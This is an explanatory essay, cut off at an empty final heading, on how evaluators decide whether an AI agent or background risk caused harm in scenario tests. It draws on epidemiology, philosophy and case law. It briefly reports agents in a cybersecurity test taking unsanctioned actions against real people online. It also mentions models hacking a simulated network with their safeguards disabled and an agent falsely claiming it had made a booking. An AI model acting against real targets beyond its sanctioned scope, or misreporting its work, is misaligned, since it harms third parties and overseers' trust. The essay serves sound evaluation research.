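# Deciding whether an AI or background risk caused the harm in a scenario evaluation

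## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A scenario evaluation is a test that places an AI in a constructed situation and records what it does and how the situation ends. The situation may be a simulated war, a company network to break into, or a regional power grid under strain. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers run these tests to find out what a model might do before anyone relies on it. Some runs end in catastrophe, and evaluators then have to decide whether the AI caused it or it would have happened anyway.

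Suppose an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools over many steps) runs a simulated regional power grid. Evaluators test it in 100 storms, and 30 of them end in a regional blackout. For comparison, they also test a standard controller, the automatic software that would otherwise run the grid, in 100 similar storms, and 20 of those end in a blackout.

The background risk is the chance that the harm occurs without the AI action under study. In this scenario it is the controller's 20%, because some storms are severe enough to cause the harm anyway. To estimate it, evaluators need a baseline, which is the alternative course of events with which they compare the actual one. The baseline here is the standard controller at the switches, and a different baseline would give different answers. Evaluators can calculate three common measures from the two rates.

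| Measure | Calculation | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | Rate with the AI minus rate under the baseline | 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points |
| Relative risk | Rate with the AI divided by rate under the baseline | 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5 |
| Attributable fraction | Risk difference divided by rate with the AI | 10 ÷ 30 = one third |

So the agent adds ten blackouts per 100 storms, a blackout is 1.5 times as likely with the agent in charge, and a third of the agent's blackouts are beyond what the controller would have had. Climate scientists do the same calculation for extreme weather. *DADA* (2015), a paper on tracing weather events to their causes, gives the attributable fraction as 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₁ is the probability of the event in the actual world and p₀ is its probability in a world without the suspected cause. An evaluator who publishes only the 30 blackouts has given p₁ but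 not p₀, and attribution needs both.

The word "comparable" matters here because if the agent drew the January storms and the controller drew the June ones, the weather alone might explain the 10 points. Exchangeability, which *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) explains, rules this out. It means that the controller would have done about as well with the agent's storms as it did with its own. Assigning the storms at random is the simplest way to achieve this.

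A hundred storms each is also a small sample. The usual 95% margin on the difference is about 12 points either way, so the true effect could be anywhere from 2 points fewer blackouts to 22 points more. With 1,000 storms each and the same rates, the range would shrink to roughly 6 to 14 points more. A harder problem remains even if 30% and 20% are the true long-run rates, so we assume from here on that they are.

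### A rate and a single run

Storm 57 ended in a blackout. The attributable fraction is one third, but it is a common mistake to infer from this that the agent caused the blackout with probability one third.

Two different questions are in play, and the statisticians Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, separate them with a headache. Ann is wondering whether to take an aspirin. In a large trial, 30% of people who took one recovered, against 12% of those who did not, and that is all she needs in order to decide. Now suppose she has taken the aspirin and the headache has gone. Was it the aspirin? No event is uncertain any more. What remains uncertain is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, and nobody can watch Ann both take and not take the same pill on the same evening. (Lawyers put the question as the but-for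 test: would the harm have occurred but for the act?)

The grid has the same structure. The evaluators know the totals, but they can't tell from them which storms the agent and the controller would both have lost. Here are two worlds that fit the data equally well, each showing what would have happened in the agent's 100 storms under each operator.

| Fate of the storm | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
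| Blackout under both | 20 | 0 |
| Blackout under the agent only | 10 | 30 |
| Blackout under the controller only | 0 | 20 |
| No blackout under either | 70 | 50 |

In both worlds, the agent has 30 blackouts and the controller would have had 20. In World A, the agent has blackouts in the same 20 storms as the controller and in ten more, so it caused 10 of its 30 blackouts. In World B, the agent prevents all 20 of the controller's blackouts but has 30 in storms the controller would have handled, so it caused all 30.

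The quantity in dispute is the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the harm would not have occurred if the AI had not acted, given that the AI did act and the harm did occur. Dawid and colleagues, who call it the probability of causation, show that data of this kind give only a lower and an upper limit for it. The lower limit is the attributable fraction, 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk. The upper limit is the rate of escaping harm under the baseline divided by the rate of harm with the AI, or 1 if that ratio exceeds 1. The probability is between one third and 1 for storm 57, and between 0.6 and 1 for Ann. These limits also assume that nothing else distinguishes the case from those in the data, so an evaluator who knows that storm 57 was unusually violent should not use them without adjustment.

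A relative risk above 2 would guarantee that the agent more likely than not caused a given blackout. At 1.5, the probability that it did could be above or below 50%. A larger relative risk raises the minimum probability. The epidemiologists Doll and Hill found in the 1950s that people who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of nonsmokers. If smoking explains the whole gap, the probability that it caused any one of these smokers' deaths from lung cancer is at least 90%.

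The attributable fraction equals the probability of necessity only if the agent never succeeds in a storm where the controller would have failed, as in World A. *DADA* cites work showing that the two are equal for weather under realistic assumptions. The condition seems much less plausible for an AI agent, because a language model and a conventional controller run a grid in quite different ways, and each would probably succeed in some storms where the other fails.

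The rates can be identical while the causes differ. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die. But only the second treatment kills patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of all patients treated. Similarly, an agent could have the same blackout rate as the controller, and so a risk difference of zero, yet have caused every blackout on its record.

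The risk difference also misses harm that the agent only made happen sooner. Suppose the agent trips a line at noon and the region goes dark, when the storm would have brought the grid down at four o'clock anyway. The day has one blackout with or without the agent, so the case adds nothing to the risk difference for that day, even though the agent caused the blackout at noon. Epidemiologists call such a case etiologic, because the exposure was a cause of it, but not excess. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that an excess case would not have occurred within the study period without the exposure. Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in 1988 that the standard calculation counts only the excess cases. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, it therefore generally understates the share of cases that the exposure caused, by an unknown amount. Höfler calls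 confusing the excess share with the etiologic share "a common fallacy".

American courts call the two questions general causation (whether a substance can cause a disease) and specific causation (whether it caused this plaintiff's disease). Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for judges, say that drawing conclusions about one plaintiff from group studies is "beyond the limits of epidemiology", but note that courts have a large body of precedent for doing so.

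Evaluators do not always need to go from the rate to the counterfactual. The rate is enough for a utility deciding whether to install the agent, but someone explaining storm 57 to a regulator needs the counterfactual. It may be possible to run a simulated storm again, unlike a headache in a trial.

### The other suspects

The agent's action is one possible cause of a blackout. Other actors in the scenario could also cause it, such as a simulated operator who ignores a warning or a neighbouring utility that refuses to sell power. So could exogenous events, which are events in the simulation that no agent in it chose, such as a lightning strike on a substation. The evaluator could also be a cause, having picked the storms, written the instructions and decided which switches the agent could reach.

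Evaluators tend to leave themselves off this list. An exception is *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 the institute found that agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Its explanation covers several of the candidates above. The agents pursued the goal persistently. The institute had given them open internet access and had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. In some runs, errors in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the task's scope. Other people also affected the outcome, since human reviewers stopped the most serious attempt.

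AISI also reports that the agent still behaved this way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed. This is a small piece of causal evidence, because it means the faulty prompt was not necessary for the behaviour, though the prompt may well have made it more frequent.

More than one candidate can be a full cause of the same outcome, so the outcome can't be divided into shares among them. Suppose the evaluator left a backup line out of the simulated grid, and the agent was slow to shed load (to cut off some customers to save the rest). Either the line or a quicker agent would have prevented the blackout, so the missing line and the agent's slowness were each a full cause of it. Dawid and colleagues make the same point about a man who smoked for 20 years beside a polluted road and developed lung cancer. The probability that smoking caused the cancer and the probability that the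 air caused it can add up to more than 1. An evaluator who reports "60% the agent, 40% the scenario" may have a sensible view about responsibility, but those percentages are not measurements.

Even a very lopsided result leaves this issue open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network that those two OpenAI models compromised in every completed run and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised. With Sol as the baseline, the background rate is zero and the attributable fraction is 100%, so apart from sampling error, the attribution holds for each successful run as well as for the overall rate. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports. If Sol had the same head start, the comparison between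 the models is still valid, but GPT-6.2 Astra's successes may have needed the error as well as the model.

### How a test is built, and where background risk gets in

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, names the parts of an evaluation. A task is one problem for the agent to solve, with fixed inputs and a rule for what counts as success. A trial is one try at that problem, which the grid example calls a run. The transcript is the complete record of the run. The outcome is the final state of the environment, which may not match the agent's account of it. For example, a booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, scores the transcript or the outcome.

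On the grid, the prompt sets the agent's goal and limits. If it forbids cutting power to a certain district, some storms may be impossible for any agent to manage. The tools are the switches and forecasts the agent can use. Without a tool for importing power, the agent will fail in any storm that requires imports. The environment includes the weather, the ageing lines and the neighbours, which account for most of the background risk. The ending rule determines when a run stops, and a run of 72 simulated hours exposes the grid to the weather for three times as long as a run of 24. The grader applies a threshold for a "regional" blackout, and if that threshold is too low, local outages will count as catastrophes.

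Faults that affect both the agent and the controller raise both blackout rates, so the comparison shows them as background risk. Faults that affect only the agent are more misleading, because the extra blackouts they cause appear in the risk difference and look like the result of the agent's bad judgement. For example, the controller does not read prompts, so a prompt's ban on cutting off a district constrains only the agent unless the evaluators program the same ban into the controller. Tool calls that time out also slow only the agent.

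Such faults can be large. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks with random results that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools), the score was 95%. Anthropic made both changes before reporting the new score, so how much each contributed to the 53-point gain is unknown, but most of the original failures were not due to the model's inability to do the work.

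The guide also recommends starting every run from a clean environment, because leftover files or a memory shortage can make many runs fail together. The margin of 12 points would then be too narrow, since 100 storms that share a fault provide less information than 100 independent ones.

### Blaming too much and excusing too much

An evaluator who ignores background risk attributes 30 blackouts per 100 storms to the agent when it added 10. The developer may then spend months retraining the model to prevent blackouts that would have happened without it. This error is most likely when the evaluator relies on a single dramatic run. Over ten storms, the chance of at least one blackout is 97% with the agent and 89% with the standard controller, so the evaluator would probably have an alarming run to report in either case.

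The opposite error is to subtract too much, for example by misusing the attributable fraction. In World B, the agent caused all 30 blackouts, including the one in storm 57. Someone misusing the fraction would reason that two thirds of the blackouts would have happened anyway, so the agent probably did not cause that one.

Another way is to pick a flattering baseline. Developers increasingly report marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, competitors' models and their own previous model. The paper warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the baseline shifts and absolute risk, the total with nothing subtracted, rises undetected. Suppose there are 20 blackouts per 100 storms under the controller, and each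 new version of the grid agent adds 2 more. Every version passes a test that allows 2 points of added risk over the previous version, but by the fifth there are 30 blackouts per 100 storms.

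## How law and philosophy decide what caused a harm

The two blackout rates don't show whether the agent caused the blackout in storm 57. Judges constantly have to answer this kind of question about a single fire or death, and philosophers have argued over the same cases for decades. Both groups usually start with the but-for test, which fails in the cases that should worry an evaluator most, where another source was already going to cause the harm.

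### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by far the dominant explicit test for causation in Anglo-American law is whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's act. Courts use this test for both crimes and torts (wrongs for which injured people can sue).

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis turned the same idea into a theory of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) covers in detail. Lewis ranks possible worlds, complete ways things might have gone, by how closely they resemble the actual one. The statement "if the agent had left the switch alone, the lights would have stayed on" is true if some world where the agent leaves the switch alone and the lights stay on is closer to ours than any world where it leaves the switch alone and they go out. In the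 closest worlds, the past normally matches ours until just before the act, and events then follow the laws of nature. So an evaluator can't argue that the lights would have stayed on because the agent would have left the switch alone only in a milder storm, which the grid would have survived.

It is much clearer what to remove from the story than what to put in its place. Suppose a defendant destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a sailor falls overboard and drowns. Without the defendant's act, the preserver might have been on its hook, or the heavy seas might have destroyed it instead. Even if it had been on its hook, nobody might have thrown it in time or far enough. In the grid example, an evaluator who removes the agent's order again has to choose a baseline, by imagining the standard controller, a human operator or nobody at the switches.

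The test also gives an all-or-nothing answer. Suppose the sailor was certain to drown without the preserver and had a four-in-five chance of drowning with it. A civil court requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so it must find that the defendant did not cause the death. Over many such drownings, that finding would be wrong one time in five.

### Two fires and a backup assassin

Two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have destroyed the house, so neither was a cause under the but-for test. Courts reject this result in such cases, which are called cases of overdetermination. Lewis dismissed them as "useless as test cases" because he thought people had no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, reply that almost everyone except Lewis firmly believes both fires were causes.

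The but-for test also gives the wrong answer in cases of preemption, where one cause produces a harm that a backup would otherwise have produced. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots and kills his victim. If he had lost his nerve, his supervisor would have shot her instead. The trainee's shot caused her death, but it fails the but-for test because she would have died anyway.

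Lewis answered by following the chain of events. Once the trainee's bullet is in the air, the supervisor has already held her fire, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the trainee. Each link passes the but-for test even though the whole chain does not. This works only if the backup stops before the harm occurs. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock is right behind hers the whole way, so the breaking of the bottle never depends on her rock at any point in its flight.

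Another repair is to describe the harm more exactly. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential American draft, asks whether the harm would have occurred just as it did, at that time and in that manner. If the agent blacked out the region at noon and a storm would have done so at four, the agent is a cause of the noon blackout. But this test counts far too many things as causes. A poison may kill more slowly on a full stomach, which would make dinner a cause of death. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* handles this better, using an example in which April rain delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain is a cause of the fire happening in June, but not of the fire happening at all. An evaluator likewise has to decide whether the question is about any blackout or about the blackout at noon, and should decide before knowing which choice would give the preferred answer.

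Courts sometimes decide causation by timing alone, holding that an act caused a harm only if it made the harm happen sooner. In *Oxendine v. State* (1987), a Delaware father beat his young son a day after his girlfriend had given the boy an injury that may have been fatal by itself. The medical witnesses could not say that the beating had hastened the death, so the court set aside the father's manslaughter conviction.

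### Wright's NESS test

In 1985 Richard Wright, an American law professor, proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test as a replacement, building on the work of the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the result, and the set would not have been sufficient without it.

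For the merged fires, the test goes like this:

1. Write down a set that includes the first fire and leaves out the second: the fire, oxygen, dry fuel, the wind direction, a standing house and no rain.
2. Check that the set is enough to destroy the house. It is.
3. Cross out the fire. The remaining conditions are not enough, so the first fire was a cause.

The second fire is also a cause by the same reasoning. The but-for test compares the whole actual world with a world lacking one fire. Wright's test requires only that the fire was necessary to one set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if another sufficient set was also present.

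A second fire that arrives after the house has burned down is not a cause of the destruction, because the set of conditions it would need to destroy the house includes a standing house. Wright and Puppe give the example of a victim who swallows a lethal poison with no antidote and is beheaded before it kills her. The poison did not cause her death, even though it made death certain, because the process by which it kills was incomplete. By the same reasoning, a storm that was certain to bring the grid down at four o'clock did not cause a blackout at noon.

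So under NESS, an agent can be a full cause of a harm that was certain to happen anyway. Wright and Puppe account for that certainty separately, through a "no worse off" limitation on responsibility. It can excuse a defendant whose act was a cause if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible. In the 1920s, the legal scholar Henry Edgerton found courts excusing defendants when the rival fire was natural, but today courts almost always hold them liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The distinction is still useful for evaluators, who can record what the agent's action did in the run separately from whether it left anyone worse off.

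NESS can also handle causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Suppose a grid collapses if it loses 200 megawatts of supply, and three 100-megawatt plants trip at once. Any two trips would have been enough. Each trip is a necessary part of a sufficient pair, so each is a cause.

Suppose lightning removes 200 megawatts while the agent mistakenly disconnects another 100. Wright and Puppe disagree about whether the agent's error is a cause. Wright would describe the lightning as removing "at least 100", which makes the error necessary to complete a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, so he would count it as a cause. Puppe will not describe an actual event as smaller than it was to make room for another, so she would not. Courts are also inconsistent about such minor contributors. A staged crisis can easily produce this pattern, since many scenarios are already going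 badly when the agent takes over.

Under NESS, some odd things count as causes. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on, the boulder is a cause of his walking on, because it made him duck and ducking let him continue. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, analyses a model with this structure and adds a requirement that the cause make a difference to the chain of events that produces the outcome. Without the boulder, the hiker would have walked on through a shorter version of the same chain, without the ducking, so the boulder no longer counts. Without the trainee's shot, the victim would have died through a chain that included the supervisor, which the actual killing did not, so the shot still counts. The requirement would matter for an agent whose blunder set off an alarm that led operators to save the grid from that same blunder, because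 under plain NESS the blunder would be a cause of the lights staying on.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the counterfactual but changed which facts it holds fixed. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) describes causation, on their view, as counterfactual dependence "under certain contingencies". Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) gives the simplest rule for which contingencies to allow, which is to hold other facts fixed only as they actually were.

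The definition needs a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that depends on the others. The assassins need three variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Trainee = 1, because he shoots.
- Supervisor = 1 if Trainee = 0, and otherwise 0.
- Death = 1 if Trainee = 1 or Supervisor = 1.

An act is a cause of a harm if it meets three conditions. First, the act and the harm both happened. Second, changing the act would prevent the harm when some set of other variables (possibly none) is held at its actual values. Third, the proposed cause includes nothing unnecessary, so dropping a lit cigarette can be a cause of a fire, but dropping it and sneezing cannot.

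| Step | Trainee | Supervisor | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Change the trainee's shot and let the supervisor respond | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change the trainee's shot and freeze the supervisor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row applies the but-for test, and the victim still dies. In the last row she lives, so the trainee's shot was a cause.

That last row describes a strange situation in which the trainee loses his nerve and the supervisor, who came along in case this happened, does nothing. It isolates the path from the trainee's shot to the death and is not a prediction of what would have happened without the shot. An evaluator who reports that the agent caused a blackout in this sense has therefore not said whether the region would have kept its power without the agent.

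Freezing does not help with the two fires, because the house still burns if one fire is absent and the other stays as it was. The house survives only if both are absent, so under the 2015 definition the pair is the cause and each fire is "part of a cause". The earlier versions allowed the other fire to be switched off in the test, which made each fire a cause by itself.

| Candidate | But-for | NESS | Halpern–Pearl, 2015 |
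|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two merging fires | No | Yes | Part of a cause |
| The trainee's shot | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suzy's rock, which hits first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Billy's rock, which arrives late | No | No | No |

The last two rows depend on the model. If its only equation is that the bottle breaks when Suzy or Billy throws, the two throws are interchangeable, like the two fires, and no definition can separate them. The model needs two more variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and one for whether Billy's does. If "Billy's rock hits" is held at 0, the bottle stays whole when Suzy's throw is removed. A log that records only the storm, the agent's orders and the final blackout has the same defect as the simpler model. The log also needs to show which failure reached the grid.

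Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. When a case has only one set of conditions sufficient for the harm, the but-for, NESS and Halpern–Pearl tests all give the same answer, so evaluators can use whichever is easiest.

### Causes and background conditions

All of these tests count too many things as causes. England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on Scottish timber and on the oxygen in the air. It also depended on Martian spaceships not coming to Spain's aid. The tests would likewise count the invention of the transformer as a cause of the blackout.

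Hart and Honoré tried to narrow the list of causes in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They started with conditions that were necessary in the but-for or NESS sense and counted only two kinds as causes: free, informed and voluntary human acts, and abnormal coincidences. They treated the rest as background. A later event of either kind also breaks the causal chain, so whatever came before it becomes background. If a man lights a fuse beside a prison wall, the fuse goes out, and a passing stranger relights it for fun, the stranger caused the explosion, not the first man. Their rule about voluntary acts covers only humans, so it does not settle whether an AI agent's choice can make an evaluator's faulty prompt part of the background.

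The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that what counts as the cause depends on the question. "Causes and Conditions" (1965) uses the term "causal field" for the background that a question assumes. He gives the example of a man with skin cancer. If we ask why the man developed it now and not earlier, the field is his life so far, and the cause may be his exposure to radiation. If we ask why he developed it when other exposed men did not, exposure is part of the field and can't be the cause. Similarly, if an evaluator tests an agent only in severe storms, severity is part of the field and can't explain why some runs ended in a blackout and others did not.

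Other philosophers argue that what counts as a cause depends partly on norms. Suppose a gardener who was supposed to water the flowers fails to do so, and they die. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, but most people call only the gardener's omission a cause. Experiments confirm that such judgements shift with context. Halpern and Hitchcock add normality to the formal definition by excluding any contingency that is less normal than what actually happened. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote would matter only if someone had poisoned the coffee, which is less normal than nobody poisoning it, so the antidote is not a cause of the drinker's survival.

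Lewis disagreed that norms are part of causation. On his view, the Queen's failure to water the flowers is as much a cause of their death as the gardener's, but isn't worth mentioning. Suppose one evaluator expects agents to warn the control room and another does not, and an agent stays silent before a blackout that a warning would have prevented. If norms are part of causation, the evaluators disagree about what caused the blackout. If Lewis is right, they agree on the causes and differ only about which to report. An evaluator can avoid most of this trouble by writing down the expected behaviour before the test.

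The but-for test can count a coincidence as a cause. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch* (1899), a falling tree hit a speeding streetcar. At a lower speed the streetcar would have been elsewhere when the tree fell, so its exact speed passes the test. But speeding does not make a falling tree more likely to hit a streetcar, and courts usually find no liability if the act did not raise the probability of the harm, even if it passes the but-for test. This rule is sensible for assigning blame, but it could clear an agent whose blackout rate equals the controller's, even for blackouts in storms that the controller would have survived. That makes it a poor way to find out what happened in a particular run.

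### Omissions and interrupted rescues

Many of the failures that evaluators care about are failures to act, such as when an agent is slow to shed load or notices a fault and tells nobody. The but-for test treats omissions like acts, so it counts the Queen's failure to water the flowers as a cause of their death. The law usually doesn't hold people liable for failing to prevent a harm, even when acting would plainly have prevented it. The exceptions are people who created the danger, people who have undertaken the task, and people with a special status, such as parents. An agent that has taken over running a grid most resembles someone who has undertaken the task.

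The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is a much stronger defence for someone who failed to act than for someone who acted. Suppose the agent never orders load shedding, and the breakers that would have carried out the order had rusted solid. Each failure was enough to cause a blackout. If omissions were treated like two fires that were each enough to cause the damage, both failures would be causes. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts usually find no liability when several omissions were each sufficient, and they never find liability when one of them is a natural absence.

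One possible explanation comes from theorists who think of causation as a physical process. A fire physically contributes to the damage even if a second fire would have been enough to cause it. An omission makes no physical contribution, so it is connected to the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it.

Interrupted rescues fall between acts and omissions. Suppose a man holds back a lifeguard and a swimmer drowns. The man never touched the swimmer, but he prevented the rescue, and courts often treat him as the cause of the death. If a wave knocks the lifeguard down at the same moment, and either the man or the wave alone would have stopped the rescue, the man is generally not liable. If the wave would have arrived a minute later, he preempted it and is liable.

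Withdrawing help can also count as allowing a harm rather than doing it, which many moral philosophers consider the less serious wrong. English law drew this distinction in *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), when the House of Lords let doctors stop tube-feeding a man in a permanent vegetative state. Lord Goff reasoned that a doctor who discontinues life support is letting the patient die, while an intruder who switches off the same machine is killing him. The physical movement may be the same, but the cases differ in whose help it was and who had the right to end it. On the grid, an agent that stops sending its own spare power to a neighbour is closer to the doctor, while an agent that disables the automatic load shedding that would have saved the region is closer to the intruder.

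### When nobody can prove the counterfactual

A court may know everything that happened and still not know what would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Judges have developed several rules that let some claimants recover in such cases, and these rules treat background risk very differently from one another.

The substantial-factor test is the loosest. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a railway's fire merged with others before destroying the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota court upheld liability because the fire was a "material element" in the destruction. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of the law, then recommended asking whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. This test gives the right answer for merging fires mainly because it leaves everything to the jury's intuition,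 which also makes its results unpredictable when a harm was 67% likely anyway. The Institute now uses the term "factual causation" and treats the limits of liability separately.

Criminal courts can be stricter. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The Supreme Court held that a dealer cannot receive the heavier sentence for a sale that results in death if the drug contributed to the death but was neither necessary for it nor sufficient by itself to cause it.

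British courts relaxed the but-for test in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), which West, in *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, counts among the exceptions to it. A steel worker had developed lung disease from two sources of silica dust, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held that it was enough for the dust from that source to have made a material contribution to the disease. (California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from AI also uses the words "materially contribute".)

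*McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) went much further, allowing a claim where the employer was shown only to have contributed to the risk of a disease, not to the disease itself. McGhee cleaned out brick kilns. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in dust, and he developed dermatitis. He won even though doctors could say only that a shower would have lowered the risk, not that it would have prevented the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords extended this approach to workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who could not show which employer's fibres were responsible.

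Under a general rule of this kind, the grid agent would be fully liable for all 30 of its blackouts, because it raised the risk from 20% to 30%. But courts apply the rule only in narrow circumstances, mainly because the claimants could not have obtained better evidence, and that reason is weak for an evaluator who can rerun the storm.

Another approach is to count the lost chance of avoiding an injury as the harm, instead of the injury itself. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had reduced a patient's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died anyway, so the family's claim failed the but-for test. The Supreme Court of Washington still let the claim go to a jury, since the patient had certainly lost 14 percentage points of his chance of survival. Lewis similarly proposed that, for events that involve real chance,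 a cause is something without which the effect would have been much less likely. In England, the House of Lords rejected a claim for a lost chance in *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A hospital had missed a boy's hip injury, and prompt treatment would have given him a 25% chance of avoiding permanent disability. The judges held that, on the balance of probabilities, the disability was already settled when he arrived, and they awarded nothing for the chance.

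Massachusetts courts price a lost chance by multiplying the full damages by the drop in the chance of survival, following *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). The agent lowers the chance of getting through a storm without a blackout from 80% to 70%, so it would pay 10% of the losses from each blackout. Over 30 blackouts, this adds up to the cost of three, although the agent added ten. To recover the cost of all ten, a court would have to charge the agent the attributable fraction, one third, of the losses from each blackout.

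American courts have also used a numerical threshold. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), two families blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The federal appeals court required evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. This threshold comes from the civil standard of proof, which requires causation to be more likely than not. If p₀ is the rate of harm without the drug and p₁ is the rate with it, the attributable fraction, 1 − p₀/p₁, exceeds one half exactly when p₁ is more than twice p₀. For a claimant who is typical of the people studied, this fraction is a lower bound on the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the drug, so a risk that more than doubles meets the standard.

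The grid agent falls well short of the threshold. It has 30 blackouts per 100 storms, and it would need more than 40 because the controller has 20. The rule is also harsh on claimants when background risk is high. If the controller had a blackout in 50 of every 100 storms, no agent could meet the threshold, because it would need a blackout in more than 100 of them.

Even if the rate is below the threshold, the agent may still be more likely than not to have caused the blackout, because the fraction is only a minimum. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to require a doubling of risk in mesothelioma cases, and the claim succeeded even though the employer had raised the victim's risk by just 18%. The danger of requiring doubling is clearest in World B, where the agent caused all 30 blackouts and a court that required it would dismiss every claim.

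## Measuring harm against a baseline

An agent can cause an outage without harming anyone. Suppose it cuts power to one district to keep the rest of the region lit. If the whole grid would otherwise have failed, the district's customers are no worse off, even though the agent caused their outage. To decide whether the outage harmed them, an evaluator has to compare their situation with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can reverse the verdict on the same run.

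### Harm compared with a default action

The most widely accepted definition of harm, according to Richens and colleagues, is the counterfactual comparative account. It holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. This leaves open what the agent would have done instead, so Richens and colleagues ask the evaluator to name a default action. Their formula for the harm done in a single case is:

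h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Suppose an action a, taken in circumstances x, led to outcome y. The evaluator compares y with each outcome y\* that the default action ā might have led to. For each y\*, the evaluator calculates how much higher the person's utility U (a number for how well off the person is) would have been, counting zero if it would have been lower. The harm is the average of these losses, weighted by how probable each y\* is given what actually happened.

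On the grid, let U be 1 if the lights stay on and 0 in a blackout, and let the standard controller be the default. A run without a blackout has zero harm. If there is a blackout, the harm is the probability that the standard controller would have kept the lights on. Averaged over 100 storms, the harm is 0.10 in World A, where the agent caused 10 blackouts, and 0.30 in World B, where it caused 30.

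A mirror-image formula gives the benefit, which is 0 in World A and 0.20 in World B. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. That difference is −0.10 in both worlds, which matches the 10 extra blackouts per 100 storms, so the risk difference measures harm net of benefit.

The choice of default matters most when someone fails to help. Suppose Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Bob would have been happier if she had given them to him. Few people would say that she harmed him. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, her action matches the default and the harm is zero. Now suppose Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for the clubs. The default is now that she hands them over, so she harms him by keeping them. In both cases Bob ends up without clubs he would have had if Alice had acted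 differently, so the difference in harm comes only from the default.

Similarly, whether an agent harms a neighbouring utility by declining to send it spare power depends on whether the default is to send the power, which a contract might settle. Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They treat it as part of the question, just as researchers running a drug trial have to specify what they are comparing the drug with.

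Another example shows why it is worth subtracting background risk. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up to 20 times, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant penalised for variable returns never makes the $10 trade, however large the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant penalised for harm, with "leave the investment alone" as the default, makes the trade once the penalty is large enough.

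### Harm compared with a default outcome

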